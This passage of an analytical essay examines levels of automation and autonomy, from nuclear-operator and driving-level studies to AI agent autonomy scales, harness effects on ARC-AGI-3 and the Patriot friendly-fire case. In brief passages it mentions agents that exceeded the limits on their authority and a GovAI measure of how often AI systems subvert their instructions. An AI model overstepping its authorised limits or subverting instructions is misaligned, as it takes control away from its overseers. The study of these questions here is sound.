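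Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect extends to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who weren't students, and in one of those the participants were military personnel working outside their expertise. They extracted the results of these four studies and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the measure rose consistently with automation, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means there was no pattern.

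| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.816 | not given | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | not given | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | not given | not given |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | not given | 1 |

The benefit in routine conditions looks shaky here, since it appears in only one of five studies and reverses in another. The evidence about failures is much thinner, because only the study of air traffic controllers has a figure for performance on the main task after the automation failed. A single finding of no effect can't show that the effect disappears in complex work.

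The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. The method ranks two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant, so a small study can easily miss a real effect and produce a zero. The −0.816 is also less precise than it seems. It is the value one gets from just three levels of automation when two are tied, because the tie-corrected formula then gives −2/√(3 × 2). Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about this ranking method, and use it only because the 2014 analysis did. They accept that the predictions may be sound for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

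They published the nuclear experiment in full in 2019, as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Crews in a realistic simulator used computerised procedures with several degrees of automation, and more automation didn't make them any worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, while the procedure software, whose automation the experiment varied, kept working. Software that helps people deal with faults could be expected to help with a stuck valve, so the result didn't show how crews would cope if the software itself failed.

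They also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the trade-off, and that its test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. They added that with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

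Three of the four people who wrote this reply also wrote the 2014 analysis, so they were defending their own work, but the objection about the valve seems decisive. The 2019 experiment didn't refute the effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that the original analysis didn't include real operators in complex settings, and they call its application there an open question. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and it means designers of power plants and cockpits still have no dependable forecast.

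Kaber has defended levels on more practical grounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admits that individual experiments conflict, but thinks that finer distinctions between levels would give better predictions. He also argues that the existing levels are useful, and that researchers should keep them until they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a tool that predicts poorly isn't useful in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't improve its predictions. They seem right about prediction, but engineers still need some vocabulary in the meantime, and a rough one can be good enough for discussing a design.

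Endsley also took part in this exchange, with a 2018 reply called *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. The claim in her title is hard to dispute, because even a team that never uses the word "level" has to decide whether its software will suggest actions, ask for approval or act on its own. But it is still disputed whether a ranked scale helps the team make that decision well.

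Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration in which a working group described airlines that had trained pilots to use rigidly defined levels of automation. Several of these airlines concluded that the definitions assumed a hierarchy that doesn't exist, and they let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Those features include the autopilot, the autothrottle that controls engine power, the flight director that displays steering guidance, and the computer that manages the route.

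The four features fit poorly on a single scale. If a crew could switch each one on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations. One combination clearly has more automation than another only if it includes everything in the other and something extra. In 55 of the 120 possible pairs, such as the autopilot alone and the autothrottle alone, neither clearly has more. A ranking by this test, from everything off to everything on, can include at most five of the 16 combinations.

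The airlines' judgement is some evidence against the levels, because they had tried them in training and on real flights, but it doesn't measure whether their pilots flew better afterwards. Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar story from oil drilling, in which a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone there found levels useful and nobody said yes. That is much weaker evidence, since it comes only from the people at one workshop.

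### Driving levels and their three uses

Kaber's best example of a successful scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. The 2021 edition defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
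| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, under stated conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

The SAE scale avoids some of the problems with general levels of autonomy. It covers only driving, and each higher level gives the system another part of that job without taking any away. The levels are therefore in order, at least in terms of who is responsible for what. SAE also asks manufacturers to state the conditions in which a feature works, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, which largely answers the objection about context.

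The scale is useful as a description but incomplete. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that the 2016 edition excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both can take over part of the driving. A car with excellent emergency braking but no other automation is therefore at level 0. The levels are also a poor measure of ability. A shuttle that drives itself at walking pace around one car park can be at level 4, while a car that can drive on motorways and in city traffic is at level 2 if the driver has to watch the road.

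Lawmakers have to settle whether the person in the driving seat may read a book, and who is liable after a crash. The line between levels 2 and 3 is relevant because the driver can stop watching at level 3. But a legal duty needs only a clear category, not a ranking. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomous travel without using levels. It treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

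Basing the law directly on the SAE number is also risky. SAE assigns levels according to what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and no test can establish the level conclusively. If the number alone fixed the driver's duties, a manufacturer could change those duties by changing its stated intentions. A regulator would still have to check whether the feature performs as claimed.

The numbers are more likely to mislead when used for planning, because people may think a company should master level 3 before trying level 4. At level 3, engineers have to find a way to give control back to someone who may have been watching a film. At level 4, nobody has to take over, but the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. A company that wants to run robotaxis could therefore spend years solving a handover problem that its product doesn't have. The objections about teamwork and guidance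 apply fully to level 3, since its definition requires a handover but doesn't specify how to make it work.

### Levels for AI agents

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang put the user at the centre of their scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They rank an agent by the role that its user plays, in five steps:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
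3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something risky.
5. An observer watches, and can do little except switch the agent off.

They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a company could choose to run a very capable agent at level 1. In the 2013 article's terms, their scale ranks only self-directedness, not self-sufficiency, so it avoids one of the article's main criticisms, that levels mix the two. The criticism that levels aren't human-centred hardly applies either, because the scale consists of things a person does.

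The levels are still hard to put in order. Suppose one agent asks an engineer which customers should get refunds, then changes the live billing program without review. Another never asks for advice but needs approval for every change to the program. The first looks more like level 3 and the second like level 4, yet many companies would consider the first agent's freedom more dangerous. A single agent may also need approval for payments but not for web searches, so a company would have to set the level task by task, as the Board's argument about drones implies.

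Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest that outside bodies could issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The categories could serve this regulatory use reasonably well. But a certificate only limits an agent's authority, and some recent agents have exceeded the limits on theirs. An issuing body would also need evidence of the agent's competence, which this scale excludes by design.

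Anthropic is already publishing figures from a ranked scale. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is meant to show the public how far AI systems are building their successors. One of its measures, the R&D Automation Index, uses levels from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted something similar but much more detailed for AI research.

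Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. At level 0 people don't use AI for the task, and at level 2 AI gives meaningful help but a person does most of the work. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5 people take little or no part.

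Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so Claude was collaborating but not leading in more than 64% of it. None of the work was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes as AI finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying the solution without human involvement.

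Rating kinds of work separately is better than giving Claude a single level. It addresses the Board's point that one machine can be at several levels at once, and much of the objection about different kinds of work. It also gives some context, because the figure applies to one company's research in one month.

But the steps still combine how much the AI does with how closely people control it. Suppose Claude writes and tests an entire experiment, and company policy requires an engineer to approve each stage. The amount of work suggests level 4, while the close direction suggests level 3. If the engineer later stops checking each stage, the rating could rise without any improvement in Claude. The increase since February could reflect better models, greater trust among engineers or both, and the index alone can't distinguish between these causes.

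Combining tasks into a percentage raises the same weighting problem as the two underwater vehicles. If AI leads six of ten tasks, and those six take up a tenth of the researchers' time, its share is 60% by number of tasks and 10% by hours. The list of tasks will also need to change if AI changes how people do research. Epoch AI gives the example of a researcher's summary memo, which AI systems might not need if they can share results in other ways.

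The ratings also depend on judgement. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". Anthropic based its index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint. The company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A jump from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come only from a change in how the raters judged the work, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

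Outside checks have been difficult so far. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers reviewed confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

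The objections about teamwork and guidance apply to Anthropic's index almost unchanged. The definition of Level 4 mentions supervision, but a Level 4 rating doesn't indicate whether the supervisors understand what they approve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, instead uses separate measures, such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. If AI led more of the work and also subverted its instructions more often, these measures would show both changes, whereas a level would show only the first.

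## Whether autonomy belongs to the machine

Bradshaw and colleagues attack the idea that autonomy is a property of the machine, which people who rank or score autonomy usually assume. They do this by rejecting the third myth, that autonomy is a widget, or separable component, and the fourth, that "autonomous systems" are autonomous.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" describes autonomy as "an idealized characterization" of how the machine, the work and the situation interact, rather than a property of the machine alone. On this view, a drone's autonomy is like a train's punctuality, which depends on the timetable, the track and the other trains as well as the locomotive.

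### The widget

The argument against treating autonomy as a widget rests mostly on the Defense Science Board's statement that autonomy is "a capability of the larger system". Elsewhere in its report, the Board explains that the usefulness of an autonomous function depends on the mission, the surroundings, the users and the vehicle. It therefore warned against adding autonomy to make up for a vehicle's bad design, because the new software adds complexity that the military services may need extra staff to handle.

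Suppose a navy installs a patrol boat's collision-avoidance software on a barge. The radar on both vessels detects small craft at 200 metres. The patrol boat can stop in 50 metres, so the software works well there. The barge needs 600 metres, so it can't stop in time when the software reacts. The software is a component that the navy can buy and copy, but the ability to avoid collisions also depends on the radar's range and the vessel's stopping distance.

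The Board's own advice fits awkwardly with this criticism. It told the services to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, and to start at least one project that "decouples autonomy from the vehicle", which sounds a lot like treating autonomy as a widget. The two positions are compatible if the services can reuse a program but have to check how it performs in each new vehicle. But this makes the widget belief less of a myth, because engineers do build parts that make machines more autonomous. They would be wrong, though, to predict the result from the part alone.

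### The thermostat and the Navy SEAL

Bradshaw and colleagues say that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because nothing and nobody can perform competently in every task and situation.

A thermostat runs unattended and acts without instructions, at least until it drifts out of calibration, but only because its task is so small. The same thermostat would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. According to the Defense Science Board, engineers first used the word "autonomy" for a similar device, the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines.

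The other example is a Navy SEAL, a special-operations sailor whom most people would consider highly autonomous. He depends on his teammates for jobs no individual can do, and the team depends on the wider naval mission and on other units nearby, some of them civilian.

The SEAL is the weaker example, because depending on others doesn't make someone less autonomous. A SEAL who calls for a helicopter has decided for himself that he needs one. He can also recognise that a plan no longer fits the situation and make a new one, which a thermostat can't do. The examples show only that both the SEAL and the thermostat have limits, but a good account of autonomy should also explain why almost everyone would call the SEAL more autonomous.

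### The competence envelope

Those limits define what Bradshaw and colleagues call a competence envelope, the range of conditions in which a machine performs as designed. Software can do excellent work without supervision inside this envelope and still fail badly outside it.

A heating system shows how an envelope works. A thermostat is set to 20 °C in a house that loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat per degree of difference between inside and outside. The heater produces at most 5 kilowatts, so it can maintain a difference of 5/0.2 = 25 degrees, which puts the edge of the envelope at an outside temperature of −5 °C. At −15 °C the heater runs constantly and the house settles at 10 °C, even though the thermostat has worked correctly by detecting the cold and switching on the heat. If the owner then insulates the house so that it loses only 0.125 kilowatts per degree, the heater can maintain a difference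 of 40 degrees, and the edge moves to −20 °C without any change to the thermostat.

The thermostat example is good support for the idea that autonomy depends on an interaction, because the limit of what the thermostat can handle depends on the heater, the walls and the weather. That limit is dangerous because the thermostat does the same thing at −15 °C as it does on a chilly day, so the owner can't tell from its behaviour that it has passed its limit.

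Unlike the house, which gets cold gradually, some machines fail suddenly. A drone that lands by recognising painted markings might make a thousand perfect landings and then miss the runway the first time snow covers the markings.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that in most cases a machine's tasks and goals are fixed and defined in advance. This was a fair description in 2013, but it doesn't fit current AI agents, which accept a new task in a sentence of ordinary English. Such an agent still has a competence envelope, but its owners know less about its limits because nobody designed it for one particular task.

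### Does "misnomer" follow?

The argument about the name is that "autonomy" applies either to nothing or to nearly everything, depending on how it is defined. No machine or person has autonomy if it means competence everywhere, but a thermostat and almost every other working device have it if competence within some bounds is enough.

Both halves are true, but the same reasoning would rule out many useful words. No solid dissolves in every liquid, and nearly every solid dissolves at least slightly in something, so "soluble" would also be a misnomer. Chemists avoid the problem by stating how much of a solid dissolves in a particular liquid at a particular temperature. At room temperature, a litre of water dissolves about 360 grams of table salt but only about a hundredth of a gram of chalk. Salt's solubility depends on the liquid and the temperature, but it is still a property of the salt,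 even when the salt is dry.

People can talk about autonomy in the same way, by naming a task and a set of conditions. A machine is autonomous at the task in those conditions if they all lie inside its competence envelope. The dilemma covers only the two extremes, where the conditions include everything or hardly anything, but most useful claims fall in between. A drone that can patrol without help in winds of up to 40 knots is more autonomous at patrolling than an otherwise identical one that has to land at 15 knots, and this is a difference between the drones.

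So "misnomer" is too strong, and Bradshaw and colleagues still use "autonomous systems" for the machines they want people to build. Their better point is that talking about autonomy without stating the assumptions behind it is dangerous. Everybody assumes water when someone says that sugar is soluble, but people may assume different conditions when someone says that a drone is autonomous. A general may be imagining a battle with jammed radios, while the manufacturer is imagining a clear day at the test range.

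The comparison with solubility works only for self-sufficiency. Self-directedness is partly a matter of permission, which is more like a driving licence. Two identical drones can fly equally well, but the authorities may let one cross a city and ground the other, and inspecting the drones wouldn't reveal the difference. Permission is a part of autonomy that doesn't belong to the machine, and Bradshaw and colleagues could have made a stronger case by using their own distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness here.

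### A definition that excludes the thermostat

One can also escape the dilemma by denying that autonomy is just competence. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compared a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football robot and a self-driving car. He defined autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the surroundings, and he divided it into five functions:

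- Perception is interpreting unclear or ambiguous information from sensors.
- Reflection is building a model of the surroundings and keeping it up to date.
- Goal management is choosing the goals that suit the situation.
- Planning is working out how to achieve them.
- Self-adaptation is learning, and changing the other processes as a result.

An autonomous agent performs at least one of these five functions. The thermostat performs none, since it only switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another. The chess robot chooses between strategies and plans its moves, but it can see the whole board and faces no uncertainty in its surroundings. The car needs all five, because other vehicles come and go unpredictably and their goals may conflict with its own.

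This definition explains the difference between the thermostat and the SEAL, and it separates autonomy from doing a job well. A thermostat that learns when a family usually comes home would count as autonomous even if it kept the house less comfortable than the plain thermostat did.

"At least one" is a low bar, since a camera that only reads number plates would pass it by interpreting images. Sifakis also gives two reasons for excluding the thermostat, and one of them depends on the room. He says the thermostat can fully observe and control the room, so its readings need no interpretation. But if sunlight fell on the sensor, the readings would need interpretation, and the thermostat would be no more autonomous. The exclusion should rest on his other reason, that the thermostat follows a fixed rule for fixed goals.

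Sifakis's account also partly supports the widget idea, because he presents the functions as modules that engineers can design. But the modules rely on stored knowledge of the objects the machine may meet, how those objects behave, and which maps to use. An engineer who moved the planning module from a chess robot to a car would have to replace almost all of that knowledge. Sifakis also observes that in many factories the machines are merely automatic, and the staff who supervise and coordinate them provide the autonomy. This is close to the Defense Science Board's view that autonomy is a capability of the larger system.

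Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, draws the line between automatic and autonomous more precisely. She calls a decision autonomous if it is the rational choice given what the system currently believes. In one example, a car doesn't know which of two positions it is starting from. It should turn in one and drive on in the other, so its beliefs don't favour a single action. An engineer who knows the true position can still program the correct moves. The car then behaves perfectly, but it is automatic because the engineer made the decision. If this is right, no one can tell from a machine's success alone whether it is autonomous. The engineer could enable the same car to decide for itself by giving it the missing knowledge or a better sensor.

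### Stating the conditions

Engineers can limit the claim that a machine is autonomous by stating its operational design domain, the set of conditions they built it for. SAE asks manufacturers to do this for driving features. A robotaxi company might specify the mapped streets of one city, speeds of up to 50 km/h and no snow. SAE's driving standard, as Rakow notes, avoids the word "autonomy" altogether, so its writers partly share the 2013 article's discomfort with the term.

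The operational design domain that designers state for a machine may not match its competence envelope, which depends on how the machine actually performs. If a driverless taxi company's stated domain includes heavy rain that its taxis can't handle, passengers are in danger. If the domain excludes heavy rain that the taxis can handle, the company loses fares on wet days. A taxi also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, which is easy at a city boundary but harder when rain is gradually getting heavier.

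Checking that the domain lies inside the envelope is a lot of work. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether there are roadworks, produce more than a million combinations. Testers can try only a sample of these, and they can't test conditions that nobody has thought of. Rakow's framework assumes that designers already have a model of the world in which the machine will work. She leaves open how far the real world can differ from that model before the machine's beliefs cause it to fail.

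So an operational design domain meets the demand that designers state their assumptions, but it doesn't settle what happens at the edge of that domain. Writing one is also much harder for an AI agent that accepts any request a user can type.

### One model in two harnesses

Engineers can test where an AI agent's competence comes from by keeping the model fixed and changing its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with GPT-6 Astra on its reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games.

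ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
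|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's headline scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with a custom adapter, as Buntz (2026) reported on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model did far better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

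These results fit the idea of an interaction unusually well. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the adapter. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since scores near 100% have little room to vary. Still, how much reasoning effort helps this model depends on the harness.

Press coverage showed how easily people credit the model alone for a result that also depended on the harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement, so the model matters too.

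The results also contain the best evidence for the widget belief, since a harness is a component and adding this one helped a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness, which also retains reasoning and condenses conversations. The same kind of component therefore worked for two models, but both were OpenAI models using features that OpenAI had designed, on games that reward a long memory. The component would presumably add little to a task that takes only one short answer.

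ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, much as a chemist compares solids in the same liquid. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. Both scores are legitimate as long as each is reported with its harness.

All of this concerns capability, not freedom to act, since ARC Prize didn't give the model more authority in the adapter.

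### How independently agents work in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring freedom to act. It uses "autonomy" to mean how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. It calls this "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product. Anthropic, which sells the models, takes almost the same position as the 2013 paper.

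The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They also used data from the interface through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. This data covered a much wider range of work, but showed only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message.

Anthropic timed how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause. The steady rise supports that inference but doesn't prove it, because users may take weeks to trust a new model with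 longer tasks, which would smooth out the jumps. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that this was partly because the number of users doubled, which would mean that a change in the users altered the agent's measured autonomy.

Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

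The model also limited its own independence. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The product's influence is harder to see because all the users had much the same version of Claude Code. By default, it requires approval for each action, so some of the shift among experienced users may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

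Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than they get. When its own staff used Claude, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. As with the Mars rovers, one would also need to know the consequences of the failures.

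Claude rated the autonomy and risk of 998,481 tool calls by the other companies' agents, each on a scale of 1 to 10. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These estimates of human involvement could be too high, because Claude sometimes saw it where there was none, or too low, because some companies may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest were probably security tests.

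The autonomy ratings raise the same problem as the thermostat, because they reflect how little people direct the agent rather than how much it can do. Routine checks that a computer system is running properly scored 8.0, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6. Both jobs look highly autonomous because nobody directs them step by step, but they are simple, and Sifakis might find little planning or adaptation in them.

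In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose measuring autonomy without running the agent, by scoring its code on the impact it allows and the oversight it provides. This is cheaper and safer than testing the agent on real tasks, and it could show that a program lets an agent delete files without asking. But it treats autonomy as a property of the software, even though a new user and an experienced user of Claude Code can run the same code, and one may approve every action while the other lets the agent act without approval.

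## Whether autonomous machines still need people

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent work without approval more often than beginners did, but they also kept watching it and interrupted it more often. Bradshaw and colleagues expect people to keep providing this kind of oversight however good machines become. The fifth myth on their list is that full autonomy makes it unnecessary.

"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" makes two claims against the idea that autonomous machines no longer need people. The first is that people make up for what machines can't yet do. The second is that joint work is part of the mission itself, so people would still have a role even if the machine had no shortcomings. As evidence, the paper lists the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, NASA's rovers, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites.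 Nearly all relied on experts in crucial roles.

The list supports the claim about shortcomings well, but it gives little support to the claim about the mission, because every machine on it had plenty of shortcomings. Suppose a robot crawls through a collapsed building. An operator steers it over the rubble because it keeps getting stuck, and a structural engineer looks at the first pictures and decides which wall to examine next. A better robot would make the operator unnecessary but might not change the engineer's job. Someone who sees only two experts beside the robot can't tell that they are there for different reasons.

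Bradshaw and colleagues also hedge the claim about the mission by writing that joint work was "or should have been" part of these operations, which turns a description into advice. If an organisation left people out and did well, Bradshaw and colleagues could still answer that it should have included them. They also make an exception for some factory jobs, which limits the claim to difficult work in changing surroundings. That limit is reasonable, but a critic could fairly object if they stopped calling a job difficult once a machine could do it alone.

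### What a falling headcount would show

Counting the people per machine is an obvious way to test the fifth myth, but it tests one claim better than the other.

The claim about shortcomings would be wrong for a particular job if the machine needed close to zero hours of human work per unit of output, while its results stayed at least as good and it handled the same range of conditions as before. A robotaxi company could cut its staff by refusing to drive in rain, leaving stuck cars where they are, or moving the work to a contractor, but none of these would show that its cars need people less.

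The claim about the mission could still be true even if the company had no staff. A robotaxi firm might get 10 requests for help per 1,000 trips, eight from cars that can't tell whether a lane is closed and two because a police officer or a passenger needs someone to talk to. Better software might reduce the lane requests to one without changing the number of requests from people who need to talk. People would then have far fewer software failures to make up for, but the need for coordination would be the same.

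If the car's software learned to talk to police officers itself, the firm would need fewer employees, but the car would be doing more work with people, which is what Bradshaw and colleagues want. The claim about the mission would fail only if hardly anyone had to coordinate with the car, and if passengers, police and other road users were no worse off. Testing it therefore requires counting the car's exchanges with everyone it deals with, as well as the firm's employees, and tracking whether those exchanges fall towards zero.

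### A distant spacecraft and a smaller crew

Bradshaw and colleagues trace the fifth myth partly to machines that had to work alone. Their example is NASA's Remote Agent, a software architecture for directing spacecraft on distant planetary missions. Its designers deliberately left people out of the control loop because radio signals take too long to make the round trip. If a spacecraft is 300 million kilometres away, reporting a fault and receiving an answer takes about 33 minutes, which is too long if the fault would drain the battery in 20.

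The delay is a good reason to automate the decision, but it isn't evidence that the software decides better than an engineer would, because the software only has to do better than having no one there to decide. Researchers who took the Remote Agent as a model for machines in general were copying a solution to a problem most machines don't have. A warehouse robot, for example, is a few metres from someone who can help it.

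The case also shows that people can shape a decision without being present when it is made. NASA wanted the spacecraft to use unexpected scientific opportunities. But a plume of gas is an opportunity only if scientists care about plumes, so somebody has to tell the software what is worth photographing. This is joint work in a loose sense, although people may do their part years before the decision.

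The other motive was to save on salaries, which Bradshaw and colleagues observe are the largest part of the cost of systems that combine people and technology. The US Navy hoped to do this with smaller crews, in a programme called Human Systems Integration. Bradshaw and colleagues object that developers typically built the new machines without much thought for how people and machines would depend on each other.

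In its discussion of the fifth myth, "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" doesn't report how the smaller crews fared, so the Navy case is not evidence for or against the claim that the hope was mistaken. To judge the case fairly, auditors would have to count staff off the ship as well as the crew. If new machinery reduced a crew from 300 to 200, but the Navy needed 60 more technicians in port and 20 more instructors, it would have saved 20 posts, not 100. The auditors would also have to check how tired the remaining sailors were and how much maintenance they put off.

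### The Patriot missile crews

Hoffman and colleagues describe how the US Army acted on a similar hope with the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one and can fire on targets automatically.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Nine were successful, all against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The software had wrongly classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

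Two mistakes in 11 engagements is an alarming proportion, but estimating the chance that a Patriot would fire on a friendly aircraft also requires the number of friendly aircraft that the units tracked and correctly left alone. Hoffman and colleagues don't give that number.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, invited the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The investigators found that the crews had trusted the machine because the Army had taught them to.

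Operational tests going back to the 1980s had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers never satisfactorily fixed this in later upgrades and kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and better electronic checks for telling friend from foe. The Army didn't cover the known faults in its training, doctrine or crew procedures, so a soldier who saw the label "ballistic missile" on the screen had little reason to doubt it.

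Commanders had also drawn the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles. They emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Crews learned air battle management through rote drills, much as they learned to move and set up the equipment. The Army then moved soldiers to other jobs quickly, so a unit's newest members often ended up in the most important crew positions.

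After 1991 the Army reduced the experience level and training of Patriot crews. According to a paraphrase by Hoffman and colleagues, an officer told the investigators that the Army had thought automation didn't require well-trained crews, and that he guessed the Army had been wrong.

Few cases show people acting on the fifth myth more clearly than this one. But the Patriot was far from perfect, and the Army made the mistake of removing expertise from its crews before fixing the software that mistook aircraft for missiles. The deaths therefore support the claim about shortcomings but leave the claim about the mission open, because software without that fault would have saved the three men even with the same inexperienced crews.

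Having a person make each decision to fire is too slow against ballistic missiles. The Army at first avoided using the Patriot in automatic mode because it was so lethal. But a missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds, while an aircraft at 250 metres per second takes four minutes. To defend against missiles, the Army had to let the machine run the engagement while the crew monitored it and overrode it if necessary.

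The speed problem makes misclassification worse. The crew judge how long they can wait by what they think is coming, and they learn that from the software. If it labels an aircraft a ballistic missile, they presumably believe they have seconds to act when they have minutes, which leaves them less time to notice the error.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that supervising such a machine takes more expertise than operating it by hand, because the supervisor has to recognise an unusual situation very quickly and know when to depart from standard procedure. They say it takes several years of full-time work to become merely competent. The laboratory and the air defence school tried a course in which expert instructors took an operational unit through difficult cases. Hoffman and colleagues report positive results but give no figures.

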